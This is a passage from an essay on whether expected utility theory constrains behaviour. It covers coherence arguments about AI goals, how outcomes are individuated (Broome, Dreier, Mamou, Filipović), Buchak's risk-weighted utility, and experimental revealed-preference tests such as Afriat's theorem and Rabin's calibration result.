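A utility function without dates can also explain the trader's behaviour. Perhaps they enjoy swapping, and each swap is worth 2 to them whatever the fruit, which again gives 6 − 3 = 3. Further trades can distinguish these explanations. Someone who enjoys swapping would pay a dollar to swap their apple for an identical one, while someone who cares about which fruit they have on which day would refuse. The dated function also makes a pear worthless on Monday, so a trader who maximises it shouldn't pay for one that day.

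The trader's behaviour can therefore disprove any one of these functions if it is written down in advance, but not the claim that *some* function fits. If the trader turns down the identical apple, an observer may add that swaps count only between different fruits. If the trader goes round the circle on one Monday, the observer can date the fruits by the minute.

James Dreier made this point in 1996, before Shah. Two choices happen at different times, so the orange someone gets in the first is never quite the same as the orange they give up in the second, and behaviour alone can't prove that their preferences are circular. Dreier suggested asking the person whether the difference mattered to them. If they say that an orange is an orange whatever the day, their preferences really are inconsistent, but that conclusion depends on what they say as well as what they did.

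Forbidding preferences about the past, so that people can care only about the state of the world at each moment, does not fully solve the problem, as Ngo (2019) explains in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. Someone pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to reach Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If they care about the whole journey, the trip may be exactly what they wanted. If they care only about momentary states, they still end in a different state from the one they started in, because they are a little older, perhaps sunburned, and remember the trip. The axioms don't require us to ignore such details, though we usually do.

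### When the theory can fail

Shah's function scores actions, so it works only if outcomes include actions. A drinks machine with two levers shows what happens when they don't. One lever gives tea and the other coffee, and the left lever always costs a penny more. An agent pulls the left lever and gets tea. Somebody then swaps the drinks, and the agent pulls the left lever again and gets coffee.

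If an outcome is a drink and an amount of money, the first pull shows that the agent prefers tea to coffee by enough to pay a penny, and the second shows the same for coffee over tea. No utility function fits both pulls unless the agent likes losing money. The constant function doesn't help, because an agent that likes money but is indifferent between the drinks would save the penny. If an outcome may also include which lever the agent pulled, both pulls fit a utility function on which the agent likes pulling left.

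The first pull was consistent with the theory, because "the agent likes tea" explained it well. The second conflicted with the theory only because the same drinks appeared again in a different arrangement and we had agreed beforehand that they were the same drinks.

The theory is far more demanding when the chances vary. In a world without chance, as Shah notes, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking, and one can always produce a ranking by putting whatever happened at the top. The other axioms concern lotteries. The traveller from the first section valued Bangkok at ¾ on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam therefore has an expected utility of 0.375, so the traveller must prefer it to a 37% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, but must prefer a 38% chance to it. That one answer fixes how they must rank every lottery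 over the three cities, and almost any other ranking would break an axiom. The Allais choices break one with just four lotteries over three prizes.

The theorem can also be read as a result about short descriptions. A complete list of someone's choices between pairs of ten outcomes has 45 entries. If the person's preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes gives the same information. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, so nobody could list all the choices between them, but if the person obeys the axioms, ten numbers are enough to describe them all. Shah's function doesn't shorten the description to a comparable degree. For an agent that makes twenty yes-or-no choices in a deterministic world, the function needs a value for each of two actions after each of 1,048,575 histories.

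All this depends on the same outcome appearing in more than one lottery. If "Bangkok, after turning down a gamble on Cardiff" is a different outcome from "Bangkok", we can't infer anything about the traveller's next answer from their first. There are several proposals for which differences an observer may count. Ngo points out that the theorem's axioms describe preferences at a single moment, over options of which at most one will come about. But people make choices one after another, and each choice changes the situation in which they make the next. To apply the theorem to a record of behaviour, an observer therefore also has to assume that the person's preferences stay the same between choices.

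### Two questions about a twitching robot

One defence of expected utility separates two questions that the rock and robot examples conflate. The first is whether a thing has preferences over certain options and, if so, what they are. The second is whether a utility function represents a given set of preferences.

The first question is hard. The second has a definite answer, which is often no, as it is for circular preferences. The construction seems to make the theory trivial because it leaves the first question open and then assumes whichever preferences would make the answer to the second yes.

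The defence also suggests how we might answer the first question, by testing whether an agent would choose what it supposedly prefers. Suppose the twitching robot had two buttons in front of it, one that created a world with exactly its pattern of twitches and one that created a world without them. If it really preferred the twitches above all else, it would reliably press the first button. Presumably it would instead twitch until it hit one of them by accident. Similarly, the fruit trader can insist that they love to see fruit change hands, but if this isn't true, they are still three dollars worse off.

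It is a good defence of the theory as a standard for one's own preferences. Someone checking whether their preferences are consistent can usually say whether Monday's orange differs from Tuesday's in any way they care about, and can then use the axioms to find a real conflict. The defence is less useful to an observer who can see only behaviour. A critic could extend Shah's trick to the buttons by adding 1 to the function for whichever button the robot hits. To reject this, the observer needs a reason to prefer one account of the robot to another beyond its fit with the robot's behaviour.

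### Preferring the shorter description

Simplicity is an obvious candidate. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but denies that we learn anything about the robot from it. We could send someone either of two computer programs that predict what the robot will do. One prints "twitch" again and again. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and selects the one with the highest utility, where the utility function gives 1 to the consequences of the actual twitches. The second program is longer and predicts no better. Describing a chess program as pursuing a goal does help us predict its next move, because asking what we would do if we were trying to win is much quicker than working through its code on paper.

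On this proposal, a thing has goals, roughly, if the best way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as pursuing them. "Best" may mean quickest, which depends on the observer, or it may mean requiring the shortest program, which depends on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of symbols, however long the behaviour goes on.

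In a comment on the proposal, Shah replied that many people have no better way to predict what their laptop will do than to treat it as wanting things. Shah cared about whether a system is dangerous, and this doesn't make the laptop dangerous. The objection is fair against the version that depends on the observer, but much weaker against the version about shortest programs, because an engineer's account of the laptop exists whether or not its owner knows it.

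Requiring simplicity does let the theory rule something out. If the fruit trader carries on for a year, the dated function needs a new entry for each of 156 trades, while "enjoys swapping" needs one number. But "always swaps apple for orange, orange for pear and pear for apple" is about as short, and it describes preferences that go in a circle. Simplicity therefore rules out the dated function but doesn't settle whether the trader is consistent, at least until someone offers to swap the trader's apple for an identical one.

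People also do some things more or less at random. A utility function that explains every such action exactly has to be very complicated, and a simple function that gets a few actions wrong usually describes the person better. But anyone who uses the simple function can no longer claim that the person always maximises utility, and needs a way to tell preferences from errors.

### Does inconsistency correct itself?

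Grace's reply to Shah starts from the point that an agent whose behaviour fits *some* utility function may still have preferences that conflict with each other, and that the conflict gives it a reason to change. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, and one couple is enjoying the view. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are behaving identically, but we'd expect the second to drive off once the quarrel is over.

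Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Perhaps the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wanted its owner to have a good membership and keep their money, and gave these aims different weights at each step, it has wasted money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change, it probably will.

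Grace also argues that Shah's conclusion is about what is logically possible, while we often want to know what is likely. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones might, on reflection, settle on exactly twelve. It is much less likely to come to value the exact sequence of trades it has already made. If so, a push towards consistency makes some behaviour more common and some rarer, even though it rules nothing out.

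This is plausible, but Grace limits the claim. Nobody knows how strong the push is, and it hasn't been strong enough to stop people from making the Allais choices. It doesn't act on something without preferences, like a rock. Nor does it act on an agent that truly values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, because that agent has no conflict to resolve. A trader whose tastes in fruit really do depend on the date could go on paying for ever. Some readers also objected that the inner preferences Grace describes are no easier to find than the outer ones, since we would still have to infer them from behaviour. The example of the parked cars is persuasive partly because we can ask the people in them what they prefer.

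In 2026, a critic commenting on Shah's post argued that Shah had missed how the original argument works, and pointed to training as a different source of pressure. Training an AI usually means grading its results and strengthening whatever earned good grades. A system that pays a penny for each swap and ends up with the fruit it started with will get poor grades. The critic concluded that training will remove the habit, along with any strange preference for circular histories that might have justified it. The critic thought evolution had done much the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they ranked the things they want.

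The reply was that this adds a premise the theorem lacks. An argument that AI is dangerous must show that an agent cares about outcomes in the ordinary sense, and then show what follows if it does. Facts about training may well establish that an agent cares about outcomes, and the person replying expected powerful AI systems to care about almost nothing else. But this depends on how people build the systems, and the axioms of expected utility don't imply it.

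The reply seems right on the question of emptiness, and the critic's example helps to show why. The grader has already decided that an apple on Wednesday counts as the same result as an apple on Monday, and that having three pennies fewer is worse. Once someone has fixed the outcomes like this, going in circles is a mistake that training can remove. Habits that don't lower the agent's grades can survive. If both levers on the drinks machine cost the same and gave the same drink, an agent that always pulled the left one would keep doing so, because the habit wouldn't affect its grades.

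## When do two outcomes count as different?

A grader can decide that an apple on Wednesday is the same outcome as an apple on Monday, but nobody can decide this for another person, who may care what day it is. Philosophers have therefore looked for a rule about which differences count, and many test their rules on Maurice, a character John Broome invented in 1991.

Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and sit at home. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems to him cultured, not cowardly. His preferences are

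home ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home,

which breaks transitivity, although he has a sensible reason for each preference.

The usual repair is to split "home" in two. Staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome, so Maurice's ranking becomes

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home with cowardice.

This is an ordinary ranking of four outcomes, with no circle in it.

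The problem is that the same step can make anyone's preferences consistent. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can replace A with "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and the cycle disappears, whatever A, B and C are. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, applies this step to Herb, an investor whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has strong feelings about which shares appear side by side. Once "Fiat next to Renault" and "Fiat next to Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are consistent.

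Splitting outcomes freely can make any behaviour count as rational, as Shah's utility function over histories did. This threatens a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think that no preferences are ever irrational, from moderate ones, who think that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. Many decision theorists are moderates, who ask people to be consistent but don't tell them what to want. Broome argues that if we may split outcomes however we like, no combination is ruled out, and the moderate position becomes the same as the extreme one.

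### Choices that depend on the menu

Maurice's case is not unusual. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding a second apple makes the guest choose an apple they would otherwise have turned down, which violates most of the consistency conditions that economists use.

In another of Sen's examples, the choices form a cycle. A friend offers you two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Between the two apples, you politely take the small one.

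Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without considering something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or values. Sen was also wary of restoring consistency by redescribing the options. If an apple counts as a different option whenever the menu changes, we can't apply a rule that compares choices from different menus, because the menus have no options in common.

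Some choices that depend on the menu can be explained without relabelling the outcomes. In a well-known example from 1957, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. The frog's legs suggest that the kitchen is good. Suppose a good steak is worth 1 to the diner, chicken 0.6 and a bad steak 0. If the chance of a good steak is 0.5 in an unknown restaurant and 0.9 in one that serves frog's legs, chicken has the higher expected utility in the first and steak in the second. The outcomes are the same in both restaurants, and only the probabilities differ. Maurice's case is harder because he learns nothing about home from being offered the mountains.

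### Broome: is it rational to care?

Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, that makes Maurice's evening at home worse, so he may split "home" into two outcomes. A Fiat share is no better or worse for having appeared next to Renault on a list, so Herb may not split "Fiat", and his preferences are circular.

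Broome also offers a version that allows any split but sometimes requires indifference. Herb may then distinguish two Fiats, but he must rank them level, which brings the circle back:

Fiat next to Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat next to Volkswagen ∼ Fiat next to Renault.

Both versions lead to the verdicts most people would give about Maurice and Herb, and they make transitivity a real constraint again. But they also require somebody to say what is worth caring about, which a Humean wanted to avoid, and Broome takes this to be the lesson of the example.

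Filipović objects that we often can't tell what counts as a justifier. Suppose Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after turning down real ones. If that feeling justifies counting the evening as a different outcome, why doesn't Herb's dislike of certain pairings justify a split too? The answer depends on whether the feeling makes the evening worse, but that seems to depend on whether it is reasonable to mind it, which was the original question. This makes the rule hard to apply, though I doubt many people expected judgements about what is reasonable to mind to be easy.

 

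Filipović also raises the harder question of why Maurice should care about the rule at all. If he does mind feeling silly, he gains nothing by ranking the two evenings equally.

### Dreier: preferences that no choice can reveal

Dreier wanted to defend the Humean view, and in *Rational preference* (1996) he proposed a test that doesn't depend on what is worth wanting. Maurice's repaired ranking contains four outcomes, which make six pairs, but choices between two options can reveal his preferences over only three: home without cowardice against Rome, Rome against the mountains, and the mountains against home with cowardice. Nobody can offer him a choice between only the mountains and home without cowardice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever the mountains are the alternative.

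But Maurice can imagine that choice. If, with the cowardice somehow removed, he would prefer home to the mountains, his ranking is consistent. If he would still prefer the mountains, his preferences are circular even after the split. The same is true of someone who doesn't care how the options are paired. Dreier can therefore use this test to show that some people are inconsistent without saying what anyone should want.

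Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Mauricette seems as reasonable as Maurice, yet she would not prefer any kind of home to the mountains, so she fails the test. The obvious answer is to split Rome instead of home. She then ranks Rome without homesickness first, followed by the mountains, home, and Rome with homesickness, and she can pass a test on those four. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and objects that people would have to check a great many imaginary pairs before calling themselves rational.

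Filipović objects that Herb can pass the test too. Herb may sincerely prefer "Fiat next to Renault" to both Volkswagen and "Fiat next to Volkswagen", but these imaginary preferences don't make his actual ones look any less circular. If he wants only a high return, he should say that the pairing doesn't matter to him, and then he fails the test. If the pairing does matter to him, he has another objective besides a high return, which a Humean can accept even though it is strange for an investor.

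### Pettit and Mamou: what does the person care about?

Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people want things because of their properties. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother. He is drawn to one property of the evening and put off by another. On this view, two outcomes are the same if they share all the properties that matter to the person. Maurice's two evenings at home differ because only one is cowardly.

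The view works best when the available options change. Suppose home is worth 3 to Maurice, Rome 2 and the mountains 1, and cowardice takes away 3. These numbers fit his three choices and also predict that he will choose Rome if all three options are available, because staying at home would again mean refusing the mountains. The all-purpose recipe makes no such prediction, since it treats "home when the alternatives are Rome and the mountains" as a new outcome. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) develops a related formal theory in which a person's preferences depend on the reasons that motivate them and on how they weigh combinations of those reasons.

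Pettit accepts that decision theory then depends on everyday psychology for its list of properties. Mamou finds that last step poorly supported. Also, nothing prevents Herb from caring about the property of being next to Renault.

Mamou's own proposal is to let the person making the choice describe the outcomes. Before we apply the axioms, we must assume that the description includes everything that matters to that person. Maurice's preferences are irrational if he says that three outcomes cover everything, but not if he says that he needs four. Finding the right description is a task for a separate theory, which nobody has yet worked out.

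This makes some apparent inconsistencies hard to judge. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the certain option was worded as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. Their answers conflict only if "200 saved" and "400 dead" are the same outcome to them. Under Mamou's rule, they must at least decide whether the two are the same before anyone calls them irrational.

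Filipović replies that the person's interests now determine both how to rank the outcomes and what counts as an outcome. If a person ranks the same thing in two different places, they usually have some reason, and that reason becomes a difference that the description must include. Hardly anyone would then be inconsistent, except people who can give no reason.

### Filipović: axioms for some domains only

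Filipović concludes that every limit faces the same dilemma. If the person decides which differences count, the axioms rule out too little. If someone else decides, we need a further theory of what people should care about, and rationality then requires more than consistency.

The money pump doesn't help, because it works only on things that people can trade. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to swap it for Rome, and a little more to swap Rome for staying at home. The seller then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started, even though his ranking of the four outcomes was transitive throughout. Broome compares the seller to someone who steals Maurice's shirt and sells it back to him, which would mean the loss isn't Maurice's fault. Filipović answers that the seller has used no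 trick or secret knowledge. That seems right, so transitivity between finely described outcomes doesn't protect people from the losses that were supposed to justify it.

Filipović prefers to define outcomes coarsely, as things a person can choose, trade and end up with, regardless of the alternatives. A stolen $100 still differs from a gift of $100, but staying home is the same outcome whatever else Maurice could have chosen. Maurice's preferences then violate transitivity, and Filipović thinks this may be rational because the axiom holds only within certain domains. Outside them, another rule may serve people better. For example, if Maurice takes the first option he finds acceptable, he never cycles through the options.

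This keeps the axioms strict where they apply, but deciding which domain they apply to raises the same question Broome tried to answer. Maurice and Herb both violate transitivity over coarse outcomes, and if only Maurice is reasonable, we need to know why his reasons are better than Herb's.

### Is disappointment part of the outcome?

The Allais choices raise the same problem for independence. Getting nothing may feel far worse after choosing 1B than after choosing 2B, because choosing 1B means giving up a guaranteed million.

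If that disappointment is part of the outcome, the choices no longer contradict expected utility, but the disappointment may have to be enormous. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, which Thoma and Weisberg consider plausible, and let d be the utility lost through disappointment. Option 1A is worth 1, and 1B is worth

0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 − 0.01 × d = 1.09 − 0.01d.

The person prefers 1A only if d is above 9, so the disappointment must be more than nine times as bad as winning a million is good. If the million has a utility of 1.8 instead of 1, d only has to be above 0.2. Disappointment is therefore a good explanation of the preference for people who think a million is almost as good as five million, but a doubtful one for many others.

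Broome could allow this split if the feeling makes the person worse off, and Dreier could allow it if the person would rather get nothing without the disappointment than with it. Pettit and Mamou would also accept it if the person cares about the feeling. On Filipović's coarse description, getting nothing is the same outcome with or without the disappointment.

### Caring about the whole gamble

Some people may choose 1A without expecting to feel disappointed. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak compares two people who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility has to treat Bob as if he valued the second $50 less than the first, which is false.

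Buchak's alternative, *risk-weighted expected utility*, adds a function r that describes how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and each dollar is worth 1 to Bob, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 to him, so he takes the $50.

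With more outcomes, we start with the utility of the worst one and add each improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p², option 1A is worth 1, and 1B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. Option 2A is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and 2B is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. This gives the usual Allais choices, 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A, without including disappointment in the outcomes.

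Pettigrew's *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015) argues that ordinary expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. Pettigrew's earlier post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), explains how. Pettigrew assigns utility to a prize together with the option that produced it, such as "$5 million from 1B". In Buchak's sum for 1B, the $5 million has a weight of 0.01, although its probability is 0.10. Pettigrew keeps the probability at 0.10 and multiplies the utility by 0.1, which gives the same product. Doing this for every prize turns Buchak's formula into an ordinary expected utility.

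Buchak objected that if every outcome belongs to just one option, almost any utilities and any probabilities will fit a person's choices. Pettigrew avoids this by tying the utility of each prize from a gamble to the utility of the same prize for certain, so that essentially one assignment of utilities and probabilities fits. Buchak also objected that utility should measure people's ends, and an option is only a means. Pettigrew borrows a reply from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A person may reasonably think a prisoner's death is worse if they fire the shot than if a firing squad does, so how an outcome comes about can matter in itself.

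In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that Pettigrew's method is consistent but shows that it gives no stable ranking of the new outcomes. Buchak uses a different gamble, but the same problem arises with 1B. Adding 1 to all the original utilities should change nothing, because the zero point is arbitrary.

| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if certain | 0 | 1 | 2 |
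| Utility as a result of 1B | 0 | 1.09 | 0.2 |
| Utility if certain, plus 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Utility as a result of 1B, recalculated | 1.99 | 2.18 | 0.3 |

Both versions imply the same choices between gambles. But in the first, $5 million from 1B is better than nothing from 1B, and in the second it is much worse. If the person would rather have one of these outcomes than the other, we can't tell which from Pettigrew's utilities.

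The numbers don't fit disappointment either. In the last row, getting nothing from 1B is better than getting nothing for certain. Pettigrew's explanation is that the loser at least had a chance of more, while the winner of the top prize knows it was luck. Some people may feel that way, but it is the opposite of the regret that made splitting "nothing" into separate outcomes attractive. Buchak seems right that these utilities mix up how much people value a prize with how they treat risk.

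Buchak also has to answer Pettigrew's argument from the first section, that averages make the best estimates. Suppose one bet pays 100 on heads and another pays 100 on tails. An ordinary expected utility maximiser values each at 50, and a person with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. Buchak accepts the arithmetic but replies that people need to rank their options, which is different from estimating how each will turn out. She adds that a cautious person cares more about errors when things go badly. She admits that we can then no longer think of such a person as simply trying to estimate the value of each option accurately.

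Buchak's theory has its own problem with describing outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg point out that receiving money is a gamble, because a million dollars may lead to many different lives. If the outcomes are those lives, 1A no longer guarantees anything that ultimately matters, and they argue that the theory then struggles to explain the Allais choices. Buchak defended the theory in *Replies to Commentators*. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) found technical and philosophical faults in that defence.

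### What can an observer do with these limits?

Suppose you take an apple and leave a banana. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, notes that you may have wanted to leave the banana for someone else, to take whatever was on the left, or to have an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris. An observer who allows for all these possibilities will never see the same option twice. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people care only about the goods they receive. Schwarz objects that people care about other things too, so the resulting utilities often misrepresent their preferences.

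Broome's rule lets the observer ignore Paris and the left-hand side, on the ground that they aren't worth caring about. That will usually work, but someone who does care about them will look inconsistent. Dreier's test doesn't help an observer who can't ask questions, because three of Maurice's six preferences never show up when he chooses between two options. Mamou's rule also requires asking, since only the person can say when a description is complete.

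Pettit's view gives the observer more ways to test which properties a person cares about. They can guess that Maurice dislikes cowardice, offer him all three options, and see whether he goes to Rome. In the Allais problem, they could offer 1A and 1B again with a guarantee that the person will forget they had the choice. Someone who feared disappointment should now be more willing to take 1B, while someone like Bob should still want the certain million. These tests can count against a guess, but other lists of properties will fit the same results.

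Filipović's coarse outcomes let the observer see without guessing that Maurice and Herb both choose in circles, but leave out the fact that one of them was trying not to be a coward.

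## Do people's choices fit expected utility once the outcomes are fixed?

Economists usually decide what counts as an outcome before they look at people's choices. In studies of shopping, the outcome is the basket of goods a person takes home, and in studies of risk it is nearly always an amount of money. An apple on Monday is then the same outcome as an apple on Wednesday, and staying at home is the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down. Economists also assume that people prefer more to less, which rules out a constant utility function, since that would fit any choices. Under these assumptions, people can fail a test of utility maximisation, either because they don't maximise utility or because they care about something the economist left out, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

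### Afriat's theorem

Suppose apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and a shopper spends £10 on 2 apples and 4 oranges. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends £10 on 4 apples and 2 oranges. In the first week the second basket would have cost only £8, leaving £2 for more fruit. If more fruit is better, the first basket must have the higher utility. But in the second week the first basket would have cost only £8, so the second basket must have the higher utility. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

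The shopper has violated the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. A basket is revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other would have cost no more, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from the first to the second. GARP requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, the person never bought B when A would have cost less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if all of them fit some continuous utility function that increases with every good.

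There are infinitely many utility functions to try, but Afriat's theorem reduces the search to two numbers per purchase. Let Uᵢ be the utility of the basket bought on occasion i, and let λᵢ, which must be positive, be the utility of an extra pound on that occasion. The purchases fit a utility function if we can find numbers such that, for every pair of occasions i and j,

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of basket j at the prices on occasion i − cost of basket i at those prices).

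For the shopper, this gives

U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁

U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible because both λs are positive. If a list of purchases satisfies GARP, suitable numbers always exist.

People who make many choices nearly always contradict themselves at least once, so a pass or fail isn't very informative. Afriat therefore proposed measuring how far the person's budgets must shrink to remove every contradiction. If we treat the shopper as having only £8 a week instead of £10, the rejected basket is no longer cheaper than the budget, and the contradiction disappears. The shopper's *efficiency index* is 0.8, meaning that they may have wasted a fifth of the money. Someone who never contradicts themselves has an index of 1.

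### Would random choices pass too?

Afriat's test can be very easy to pass. If a person's income doubles while prices stay the same, and they spend all of it each year, their purchases can't violate GARP, because they couldn't have afforded the second year's purchases in the first year.

Even the fruit example is an easy test to pass. A shopper contradicts themselves only if they choose from the third of the first week's budget line that has the most oranges and the third of the second week's line that has the most apples. Someone who picked a point on each line at random would do that one time in nine, so they would pass 89% of the time.

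Gary Becker had made a similar point about demand in 1962. Shoppers who split £10 at random between apples and oranges will spend £5 on apples on average. That buys 5 apples at £1 each but only 2.5 at £2 each. Random shoppers as a group buy less of a fruit when its price rises, so this pattern isn't evidence that shoppers are maximising anything.

Stephen Bronars made this a standard check in 1987 by simulating shoppers who choose at random from the budgets real people faced and counting how many fail. In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed subtracting the share of all possible behaviour that would pass from the share of people who do. If 95% of real shoppers passed the fruit test, which 89% of possible behaviour would pass, the theory would score 95 − 89 = 6 points. Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied Selten's measure in 2011 to the spending of Spanish households. Nearly all the households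 passed, but almost any other pattern of spending would have passed too.

### Fifty choices between securities

Experimenters can make the test harder by offering many budgets that cross. Syngjoo Choi, Raymond Fisman, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv did this in 2007 with 93 students, who each made 50 choices. In each choice, a student divided a budget between two securities, each of which paid tokens in only one of two possible states of the world. About four in five students had an efficiency index above 0.9, a level that simulated random choosers almost never reached. In 2014 Choi, Kariv and other colleagues gave 25 such choices to nearly 1,200 Dutch adults. Their average index was about 0.88, and people with a higher index tended to be wealthier, even among those with similar incomes and education.

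A high index shows only that *some* utility function over pairs of payments fits, which need not be an expected utility function or even a sensible one. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and a token for the first state costs 1 while a token for the second costs 2. Buying 1 token for the first state and 2 for the second costs 5. Buying 2 for the first and 1 for the second costs 4 and gives the same lottery, an even chance of 1 token or 2. Someone who buys the more expensive pair could have bought the cheaper one and spent the money saved on extra tokens in both states. They have violated *stochastic dominance*, the principle that nobody should choose a lottery if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some. Expected utility implies this principle, and so do most of its rivals.

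Testing expected utility itself is harder, because the utility function for money could have any shape. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017) solved this in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* by checking only a finite grid of payments, built from the amounts in a person's choices. If an expected utility function fits the choices on this grid, then one also fits when all possible payments are considered. Unlike the test in *Revealed Rationality*, their method also allows for people who like risk.

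The most thorough experiment of this kind is by Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*. They gave each of 168 students at two Californian universities 50 budgets, with three equally likely states and three securities. For every student they calculated three efficiency indexes, each with a stricter requirement than the last.

| What has to fit the student's choices | Students who fit exactly | Students with an index above 0.95 |
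|---|---|---|
| Any utility function that increases with tokens | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| One that also respects stochastic dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| An expected utility function | 0% | 16.1% |

If the outcomes are tokens and the three states are equally likely, none of the students maximised expected utility exactly, and about one in six came within 5% of it. The average index for expected utility was 0.852.

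Most of that shortfall has nothing to do with independence, the axiom that the Allais choices violate. The average index for dominance was already down to 0.875, and adding the rest of expected utility lowered it by only another 0.023. The first drop was larger than the second for 85% of the students. This counts against both expected utility and theories that abandon independence but keep the other axioms, because those theories can't explain the larger part of the failure. Dembo and colleagues report a related calculation by Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay, in which expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in the students' choices and a rival theory 85.2%.

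Circular preferences don't explain the GARP violations either, because every student who violated GARP also contradicted themselves between two baskets, as the fruit shopper did. With three securities, a person can choose in a circle without such a contradiction, which would have suggested definite preferences that aren't transitive.

The third security makes the test much more demanding. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but never violated dominance. Just over 20% of them had an expected utility index above 0.9 with three securities, compared with more than 80% with two. The earlier experiments were therefore a weak test of expected utility, though the same analysis of 956 people who had chosen between two equally likely securities gave a similar result.

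Individual students also behaved very differently, which the averages don't show. One spent about the same amount on each security whatever the prices were, as someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would. Another put nearly everything into the cheapest security, as someone who cares only about the average payout would. A third kept buying equal numbers of two of the three securities although their prices differed. Expected utility can't explain this pattern, but a theory that weights outcomes by their rank, such as Buchak's, can.

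One limitation is that every state had a probability of one third. Allais's choices involve a guaranteed million and a 1% chance of nothing, and people may violate independence much more when chances are very small or very large. In the 2007 experiment, 46 students faced two states that were not equally likely, and their violations of independence were about as large as the other violations.

### Total wealth or winnings?

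All these tests treat the tokens a student wins as the outcome. In Bernoulli's version of expected utility, which economists still often use, the outcome is everything a person owns. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this version can't sensibly explain why people turn down small bets.

Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 however rich they were, and that each extra dollar is worth no more to them than the one before. Let r be the utility of the last $10 they own. They turn down the bet, so the next $11 must be worth at most r. If they had that $11 they would still turn down the bet, so the $11 after that is worth no more than the last $10 of the first $11, which is at most (10/11)r. Each further $11 is again worth at most 10/11 of the $11 before it. All the money they could ever win is therefore worth less than

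r + (10/11)r + (10/11)²r + … = 11r.

Losing $110 would lower their utility by at least 11r, because the last $10 they own is worth r and each $10 before it is worth at least as much. So they must turn down an even chance of losing $110 or winning any amount, even a billion dollars. Rabin's own calculation is slightly tighter and lowers the $110 to $100. In the same way, someone who always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount.

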